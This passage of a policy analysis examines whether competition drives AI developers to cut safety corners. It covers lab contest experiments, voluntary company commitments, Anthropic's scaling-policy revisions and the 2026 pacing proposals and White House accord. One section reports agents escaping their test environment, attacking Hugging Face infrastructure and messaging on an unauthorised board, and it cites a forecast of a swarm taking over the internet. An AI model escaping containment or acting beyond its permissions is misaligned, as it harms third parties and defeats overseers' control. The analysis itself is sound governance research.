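The paper concludes that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but the experiment could not test whether reducing it would lead to fewer unsafe choices. The experiment varied the maximum risk but not the competition, so every participant had a rival and a prize for beating that rival. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, and it is unknown how often they would have done so without a rival.

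People who take risks in a race might also have taken them without a rival. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) had 240 students watch a number that started at 15 and tended to fall, and students could stop it at any time. In the contest, the student who stopped at the higher number won €1.50. In the solo version, a higher number gave a better chance of the same prize, so the best choice was to stop immediately. When the number tended to fall moderately fast, students let it run in 82% of the contests and 79% of the solo tasks. Without the solo version, one could easily have blamed rivalry for almost all of the gambling. When the number tended to fall fastest, students gambled more often alone (36%) than against a rival (26%), although that gap could be due to chance.

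Other experiments changed how intense the competition was. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave students 100 units per round to bet in a lottery with a one in five chance of winning. The student with the most units at the end of the round won cash. The best bet was always zero, because a student who bet less than everyone else would win unless a rival won the lottery. Students bet 18 units on average against one rival and 37 against three. When they also learned the winner's score after each round, they bet more than 50.

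More rivals do not always have this effect. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018), people could collect up to 100 boxes, one of which would destroy their winnings. When a better result only improved the chance of a prize, people collected an average of 36 boxes in groups of two and 35 in groups of eight. When the best result won outright, the averages were 38 and 51. This fits the assumption in the race models that the prize for arriving first has to be large. In a different setting, *Do markets encourage risk-seeking behaviour?* (Mengel and Peeters) found that trading in a market made participants less willing to take risks.

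In these contests, as in the AI race experiment, people gambled mainly with their own earnings, which a society might reasonably allow. The policy argument concerns risks to others, so experiments on how competition affects people's treatment of others are more relevant. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 research teams to design tests and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them, with or without competition. The tests measured cheating, donations to charity and generosity to other players. Competition made behaviour worse on average, but the effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random competitor would behave worse than a random person from the comparison group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

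### The missing experiment

An experiment to test the argument for binding rules would need a group without a rival, a group with one, and a group of rivals under a rule. It would also need accidents that hurt people who had no say. One version would randomly assign participants to these three groups and run them all on the same dates. Each developer would make ten moves. An Unsafe move would be faster, save the developer 5 pence, and add 2 percentage points to the chance of an accident at the end. An accident would wipe out the earnings of four people, including bystanders with £5 each.

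- **Solo:** one developer receives £5, and there are three bystanders.
- **Race:** two developers compete for £10, which goes to the one further ahead or is split if they tie, and there are two bystanders.
- **Race under a common rule:** the race is the same, but the rule forbids Unsafe moves. An inspector has a 60% chance of catching each one, and any developer the inspector catches forfeits the prize.

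A selfish solo developer has no reason to choose Unsafe, because one such move lowers its expected earnings from £5 to £4.95. In the race, a single Unsafe move against a careful rival raises expected earnings from £5 to £9.85. But if both developers always choose Unsafe, the chance of an accident is 40% and each can expect only £3.30. Under the rule, a developer that makes one Unsafe move against a careful rival can expect £3.97, so it earns more on average by obeying. The inspector has to be fallible because software that blocked Unsafe moves would guarantee the result.

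These predictions assume that people care only about money. Actual participants might protect the bystanders even in a race, or gamble when alone, as Embrey's students did. The design could also measure the hazard externality separately by raising the saving from an Unsafe move from 5 pence to 15. A selfish solo developer would then gain about 5 pence from an Unsafe move, while the bystanders' expected loss would be 30 pence.

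Finding that racing developers choose Unsafe no more often than solo developers would be the most direct evidence against the argument from competition. Researchers should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 5 percentage points, and the estimate would have to be precise enough to rule out a larger one. If both groups chose Unsafe often and at similar rates, the harm to bystanders could still justify a rule, but competition could not.

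A rule could also fail if developers under it chose Unsafe as often as those without one, or if the inspector cost more than the accidents the rule prevented. A fourth group, in which the two developers could exchange promises and watch each other's moves, would show whether a binding rule was necessary. If promises protected the bystanders as well as the rule did and cost less, that would be evidence against a binding rule even if competition had proved harmful.

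The same experiment could properly test the effect of falling behind by giving a randomly chosen developer a head start. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) describes a partial precedent, an experiment by Schwerter in which peers' earnings were fixed in advance and participants who saw higher peer earnings took more risk.

Based on the variation in choices in the AI race experiment, each group would need about 360 independent players for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. The race groups would need more, because partners influence each other. A larger sample would not be enough, because Huber and colleagues found that the true effect of competition differed so much between the 45 designs that the result from any one of them was weak evidence on the general question. Several teams should therefore build their own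 versions, with different prizes, accidents and rules.

### From paid participants to companies

Participants in the AI race experiment had two minutes for each decision and could earn a bonus of up to £5. A frontier developer's decision to release a model can involve billions of dollars, months of argument and the approval of directors, investors and lawyers. Whether needing their approval would make a company more careful than a lone participant depends on why the participant takes risks.

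Some participants take risks by mistake. The students who bet half their units in Eriksen and Kvaløy's lottery lowered their own chance of winning, and a competent adviser would have told them so. Experiments of that kind probably exaggerate how much competition increases risk-taking by companies. In the race models, however, cutting precautions is profitable, so a board with good advice might cut them more consistently than a volunteer would.

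Investors could encourage either racing or caution. Someone who owns shares only in company A wants A to win, but a fund with equal stakes in both companies would prefer both to be careful, because it shares in the prize whichever company wins and loses both investments in an accident. Lawyers would also warn a company about lawsuits, which participants never faced, but the warning would matter less where victims are unlikely to win.

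Studies suggest that competition affects even experienced professionals. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirchler and others in which financial professionals took more risk when they merely saw how they ranked, whereas students did so only when rank affected their pay. Gürtler, Struth and Thon found in *Competition and Risk-Taking* that professional biathletes took more risk when competition was more intense. But biathletes and financial professionals decide largely as individuals.

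The effect of falling behind may not carry over to companies. In the laboratory contest in Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, players who started behind tended to take more risk, but the choice also depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. AI developers use similar methods, so their gambles may well succeed or fail together too. The pattern can reverse among mutual fund managers. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites work by Taylor in which managers who were ahead at an interim review took more risk and those who were behind took less.

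Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty by running the experiment with committees instead of individuals. Each committee might have one member whose pay depends on winning, one whose pay depends on avoiding accidents, and a lawyer who must approve every Unsafe move. If committees racing a rival were still much less careful than committees playing alone, it would be harder to argue that a company's internal checks remove the effect of competition.

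## What companies did with their voluntary safety promises

AI developers' own conduct is better evidence than the conduct of volunteers standing in for them in a laboratory race. Since 2023, developers have made public promises about safety, and outsiders can compare some of these with what the companies did next.

In July 2023 the White House obtained the first major set of promises, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to search their models for dangerous weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish what their models could and could not do. The White House set no penalty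 for breaking a promise and created no way to monitor compliance.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

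OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The average was 53%. The six highest scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) each scored at least 60%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

Scores varied even more between commitments. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. The average for protecting model weights was 23%, though the paper's abstract gives 17%, apparently because the researchers gave Palantir no points when calculating that figure but full marks in their detailed scores.

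These figures measure public evidence of compliance, so they can understate or overstate actual compliance. A company that guards its model weights well would score zero if it kept the details private, which it has good reasons to do. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it.

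The study also has no counterfactual, so it cannot show what the promises caused. For example, every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies advertise anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the promise changed anything.

To measure whether the promises raised scores, a study would need scores from before the promises and scores for similar companies that never signed. For example, if signatories had risen from 35% to 53% while the others rose from 30% to 45%, the promises could account for at most about 3 of the 18 points, and for fewer if companies signed because they already planned to improve. That kind of selection seems likely. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's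 business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The companies competing hardest at the frontier have the best scores, which could be cited as evidence against the race argument. But these companies also have the most staff and money, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly do not build their own models. We therefore cannot infer how careful OpenAI would have been without competition from Google by comparing it with Apple.

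Some of the promises were too vague to break. For instance, the companies agreed to conduct red-teaming but did not specify how much. The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose next model was weaker than GPT-4 had promised very little. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

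In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several, including xAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu, had not signed the White House list. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies if it finds them.

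Three of the signatories already had a safety framework. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, almost nine months after signing and in the month of the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft.

This timing is better evidence that promises change what companies do than the White House scores are. If the four companies had worked to their own schedules, they would probably not all have finished in the same month. The promise had a date and a product that anyone could check, and it seems to have affected at least when the companies published. It is harder to find out whether a framework changes what a company does when a test threatens to delay a launch.

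### Reports of shorter testing

Most public evidence on that question comes from journalists. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI now gave testers days instead of months, and City AM relayed the claim. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The Financial Times and the Post both relied largely on unnamed people who knew how the company tested its models.

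Even if both reports are accurate, OpenAI did not break its promise to the White House, because that promise set no minimum length for testing. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming based on evidence up to the end of 2024, the year it launched GPT-4o. A company can therefore cut its testing time sharply and still get full marks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also leaves the length of testing open. Every model it covers must go through automated tests. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can request slower work, such as laboratory studies or long expert examinations. A shorter test period could therefore reflect either a reasonable decision that the model needed no further study or a response to a rival's launch date. The committee's written reasons, which OpenAI says it records internally, would help distinguish the two.

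### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model with High capability could, for example, help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

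The April 2025 version added an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. It set four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done.
2. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must acknowledge the change publicly.
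4. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information that supports this claim.

There is a real argument for such an exception, because a company's strict safeguards prevent less harm when a rival's are weak. Suppose 100 people a year seek an AI model's help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of them. Looser safeguards that stop 90 would let 9 more people succeed. But if a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 100 can get help there, and OpenAI's strict safeguards no longer prevent anything. If the rival's safeguards stop half of those who try, and everyone tries both models, about 50 people succeed when OpenAI is strict and 55 when it is looser, so loosening adds only about 5 successes instead of 9.

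This reasoning applies to people who can choose which model to misuse, but it is much weaker for accidents. If OpenAI's own model escaped the company's control, another company's carelessness would not reduce the damage. Yet the exception covers all three areas that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Much of the danger in the last area comes from the developer's own system.

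The fourth condition prevents OpenAI from becoming as lax as the least careful developer, but that developer's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI can relax its own. If the rival's safeguards stop 50 attackers, OpenAI's would be more protective if they stopped 51. The second condition is therefore the main restraint, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it does not use the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly that this baseline affected the group's judgment.

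Even so, the clause is narrower than the power OpenAI already had, since the company can rewrite the whole framework whenever it likes.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it gave up a central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic had also promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, and to pause if they were not ready.

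Anthropic's promise was always qualified. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed temporary measures when the company could not introduce the required safeguards immediately. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Holden Karnofsky also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

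Even so, the policy seems to have affected Anthropic's conduct. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said the old one had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It introduced these and other safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025 and considered their cost reasonable.

The announcement gives three reasons for the change:

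- **Unclear thresholds:** Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.
- **Politics:** governments have acted slowly, and policymakers now put more emphasis on competitiveness and growth.
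- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach:** the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic called this a collective action problem and said the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

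Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. In an appendix, it makes some promises that depend on what competitors do, mostly about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

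| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety** | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
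| **A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation where the race models predict the most danger. The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. This slightly overstates the change, since Anthropic gave up its promise to stop in that case but did not promise to continue.

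In theory, a conditional promise can work better than an unconditional one. In the payoff table for two developers, a company gains by cutting its tests if its rival always tests in full. If the rival instead promises to test in full only when the company does, the company gets 6 for full tests and 0 for brief ones. It then has a good reason to test in full, if it believes the promise and both companies can see what the other is doing.

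Anthropic's version of the promise is harder to trigger because it requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safeguards, so one careless company would release Anthropic from it. If there were five competitors and each had an independent 70% chance of demonstrating strong safeguards, all five would do so only about 17% of the time.

### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps the three promises about competitors. In other cases, it says the company would "strongly consider pausing", which commits Anthropic only to considering a pause. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

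Other changes made the policy looser or harder to apply. Anthropic must now give completely unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance previously received them. Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research twice. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly linked to automation and seems likely to accelerate further. AI that only prevents a slowdown does not count.

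This threshold now defines the "highly capable" models in the appendix. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The promises about competitors may therefore soon apply, but they may also change. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News), citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

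### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic says competition drove the change, and the new promises fit that explanation because they depend on what competitors do. But a company has an incentive to blame competitors, because that sounds better than saying a pause would cost too much.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, an independent evaluator with extensive access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such uncertainty could explain why Anthropic stopped tying fixed lists of safeguards to each level of capability, but not why the promises now depend on rivals. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous can apply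 the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did in 2025.

The political climate and competition partly overlap as explanations. Anthropic wanted government action because a law would also restrain its competitors, so without one it still faces competitive pressure. Direct pressure from officials would be a separate cause. On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary gave it until the end of the week to relax its limits on military uses of its models. But that dispute was about a different policy, and the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

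A pause would also cost a company money if it had no competitors, because customers waiting for a better model do not pay for it in the meantime. A monopolist might therefore drop the same pledge. We also cannot rule out that competition was an excuse. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the levels where the promise would have become most expensive, which is consistent with either never having meant to keep its word or having honestly meant to and then realised it could not.

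Observers disagree about that honesty. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that openness about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thanks Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) for announcing the change in advance. He still considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on, and thinks it will make agreements between companies harder. In a second post, he describes the new policy as a plan of action instead of a set of commitments.

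Later events could help to separate the explanations, because each predicts something different.

| Main reason for the change | What we should see later |
|---|---|
| **Competitive pressure** | Anthropic delays models when it has a clear lead, and accepts firm limits once its competitors face them too |
| **Unclear thresholds** | Firm commitments return as tests improve, even if competitors remain careless |
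| **Political pressure** | Commitments change with the government, even when competitors' conduct stays the same |
| **Commercial gain** | Delays are rare even with a clear lead, and rarest for the models that would earn the most |
| **A convenient excuse** | Anthropic finds new reasons not to pause when the old ones no longer apply |

Internal records would be quicker. Drafts and board papers from before February 2026 might show whether managers discussed competitors' safeguards and release dates, or mainly the revenue a pause would cost. Investigators could also look for cases where Anthropic considered a pause and ask why it did or didn't go ahead.

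On present evidence, competition was probably one reason for the change, because the other explanations don't account as well for promises that depend on what competitors do. But the change doesn't show whether Anthropic has become less careful, or by how much, because a company can drop a promise to pause before it ever has to keep it.

### A race to the top

Competition might also spread good practices. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and hoped its 2023 policy would start one. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind about eight. Anthropic also says that some companies introduced filters like its own against biological weapons, and that the frameworks influenced early AI laws.

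In the footnotes to its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. These acknowledgements give some independent support to the claim that companies drew on each other's safety frameworks. They are good evidence because a company gains little from crediting a competitor.

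Copying is only one possible cause. The British government was also asking developers for safety policies before its November 2023 AI summit, and all the leading companies were approaching similar levels of capability. Frameworks also take little effort to write, so even companies in a fierce race can produce them. Filters are a better test of whether companies will copy safety measures under competitive pressure, because filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists.

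Weaker practices can spread in the same way, as GovAI fears. OpenAI published its clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic made some of its own promises depend on what competitors do. There is no evidence, however, that Anthropic copied the idea.

Developers have also held models back. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in October 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin with a list of costly choices, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological requests aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. Calvin's own list included the abandoned commitments and a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety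 from second place".

Such delays disprove the claim that competition always forces developers to release models as soon as they can, but they are consistent with the race models, in which a company with a large enough lead can be careful. An earlier case fits those models quite well. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it had begun to release Claude now that Claude's lead over the best public models had shrunk. Its stated aim in holding the model back was to avoid speeding up AI progress, however, so this is not direct evidence that a rival made Anthropic test less.

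Public goals can also work without a firm promise. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of building an internal method for breaking through its chemical and biological safeguards that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It reported success in October 2026, almost three months before the target date. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and this kind of research need not delay a launch, so the success is weak evidence that the company would meet a goal that did require a delay.

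### When breaking a promise has a price

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which voluntary commitments do better than rules that apply to everyone. Two companies race for a large prize, much as in the AI race experiment, and unsafe development is again 1.5 times as fast as safe development. With the paper's main parameter values, the average payoffs per round are:

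| | 10% risk of disaster | 60% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Both companies are safe** | 51 | 51 |
| **Both are unsafe** | 69 | 31 |
| **One is unsafe while its rival is safe** | 137 | 61 |
| **One is safe while its rival is unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At a 60% risk the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, which a regulator can solve by punishing all unsafe development. But at a 10% risk, the same punishment would leave each company with a payoff of 51 when it could have had 69. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing unsafe development only when the risk is high, but early in a technology's history nobody may know how high the risk is.

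One proposal is to let companies choose whether to promise each other that they will develop safely. A company that refuses may develop unsafely without punishment, but one that breaks its promise faces a sanction. In the most successful strategy at moderately high risk, a company keeps its promise if its rival also makes one, and develops unsafely if the rival refuses. At a 60% risk, a company therefore gets a payoff of 51 if it promises and 31 if it refuses, so companies promise. At a 10% risk, they refuse and get 69 each. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk in either case.

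This depends on the sanction. Without it, a company at the 60% risk could promise safety, cheat and get 61. In the model, the sanction cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so the cheat falls behind its careful rival. The rival can impose the sanction itself, which slows it somewhat, or an outside institution can impose it. If punishment slows the careful company as much as the cheat, some cheating may persist. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce the promises.

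The model's definition of "over-regulation" also leaves out harm to outsiders. At a 10% risk, each company gains about 18 from unsafe development. If a disaster also did more than about 183 in harm to other people, the expected harm to them would exceed that gain, and a rule making both companies develop safely would be right. The companies would still refuse to make the promise, because that harm would fall on others.

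Companies in the model learn what works by imitating more successful ones over many races. This is not a safe way to learn about a catastrophe that may happen only once. The model's commitments are also between two companies at a time, so the results do not show what would happen to a promise among 16 companies if one refused.

Companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments did so voluntarily but, unlike companies in this model, faced no fixed penalty for breaking them. At the 60% risk, each company would then get a payoff of 51 for keeping its promise and 61 for breaking it.

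## The 2026 calls to slow down and the White House accord

A company that gains by breaking a safety promise may still welcome a limit that also applies to all its rivals. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said publicly that they wanted such limits, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord with President Trump.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for companies to improve their models more slowly. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident at OpenAI. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the proposal by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from their test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure,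 and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he never explained how he got from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards to such a drastic forecast. The objection is fair, but a developer needs to keep its agents inside their test environment even if the larger danger is five years away rather than one.

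Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and to let outsiders confirm the result, without halting training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He expects that an extra year or two of study now would greatly reduce the risk. His case is better than earlier calls for a pause because he explains what the delay is for.

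The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
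3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies. The second step could consist of checkpoints. For example, a model that can break into software by itself at a certain rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer trained it further.

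Amodei saw that such an agreement might be illegal and wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile article, quotes him as saying that regulating all US frontier companies would be most effective, because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. He proposed voluntary standards in parallel because he thought laws would take too long, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

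### What the other chief executives' support proves

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan and that their companies were still investing heavily in stronger systems.

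Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later qualified his position, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This limit differs from Amodei's. A company that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running a model that OpenAI had not released.

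A statement of support costs a chief executive very little, so it tells us little. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company truly wants a common limit and that it only wants to look responsible. Companies of the first kind would make such a statement 90% of the time and those of the second kind 80% of the time. After hearing the statement, the observer should raise the probability of a sincere wish from 50% to only 53%:

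0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

If the company instead did something expensive, which 60% of sincere companies and 10% of the others would do, the probability that it is sincere would rise to 86%.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies roughly this standard. He welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, Karpf added that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. This is an imperfect test, because a delay would have cost investors money without obviously making any model safer.

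A delay in training is a better sign of commitment. Amodei said in a post, reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In Gan's model of three equal labs, this delay would lower Anthropic's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31% if it persisted to the end of the takeoff. That is a real sacrifice, though outsiders cannot check whether the training run would have been late anyway.

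Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting in embedded evaluators but says the companies have stopped short of full employee-like access, because protecting their trade secrets makes it expensive and annoying. The companies seem to have scaled back their promise once it became burdensome to keep, much as happened with the earlier voluntary commitments.

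If the chief executives mean what they say, though, their calls for a common limit are some evidence of competitive pressure, because a company that thought it was moving too fast and had no rivals to worry about could slow down on its own. The calls don't show that any of these companies has cut tests because of that pressure, and a leading company that hoped to freeze its lead would also ask for a common limit.

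Amodei thinks that incentives also push companies toward responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This would be an example of the stag hunt incentive, in which careless companies lose researchers. However, the account comes from the company that benefits from it, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

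### What the accord contains

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he nevertheless signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord covers how companies check their models but does not limit how fast they may improve them.

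Each company promises four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out in the accord's own words:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
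3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Including training was useful because a rule covering only released models would have missed the July incident. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

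Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance, no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no method for their work and no duty to publish what they find. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor discovers a serious problem. A committee could read an alarming report, ask management to look into it and let the launch go ahead without breaching the accord.

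On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and are to announce a process for introducing the internal controls by the same day. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by then.

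These dates make part of the accord easy to check, as the deadline for safety frameworks did after the Seoul summit. Most of the companies will probably meet them, since hiring an auditor doesn't have to delay any model. Oddly, though, companies are to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, so they will negotiate the scope of the first audits without knowing the standards their controls should meet.

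### The case for the accord and the case against it

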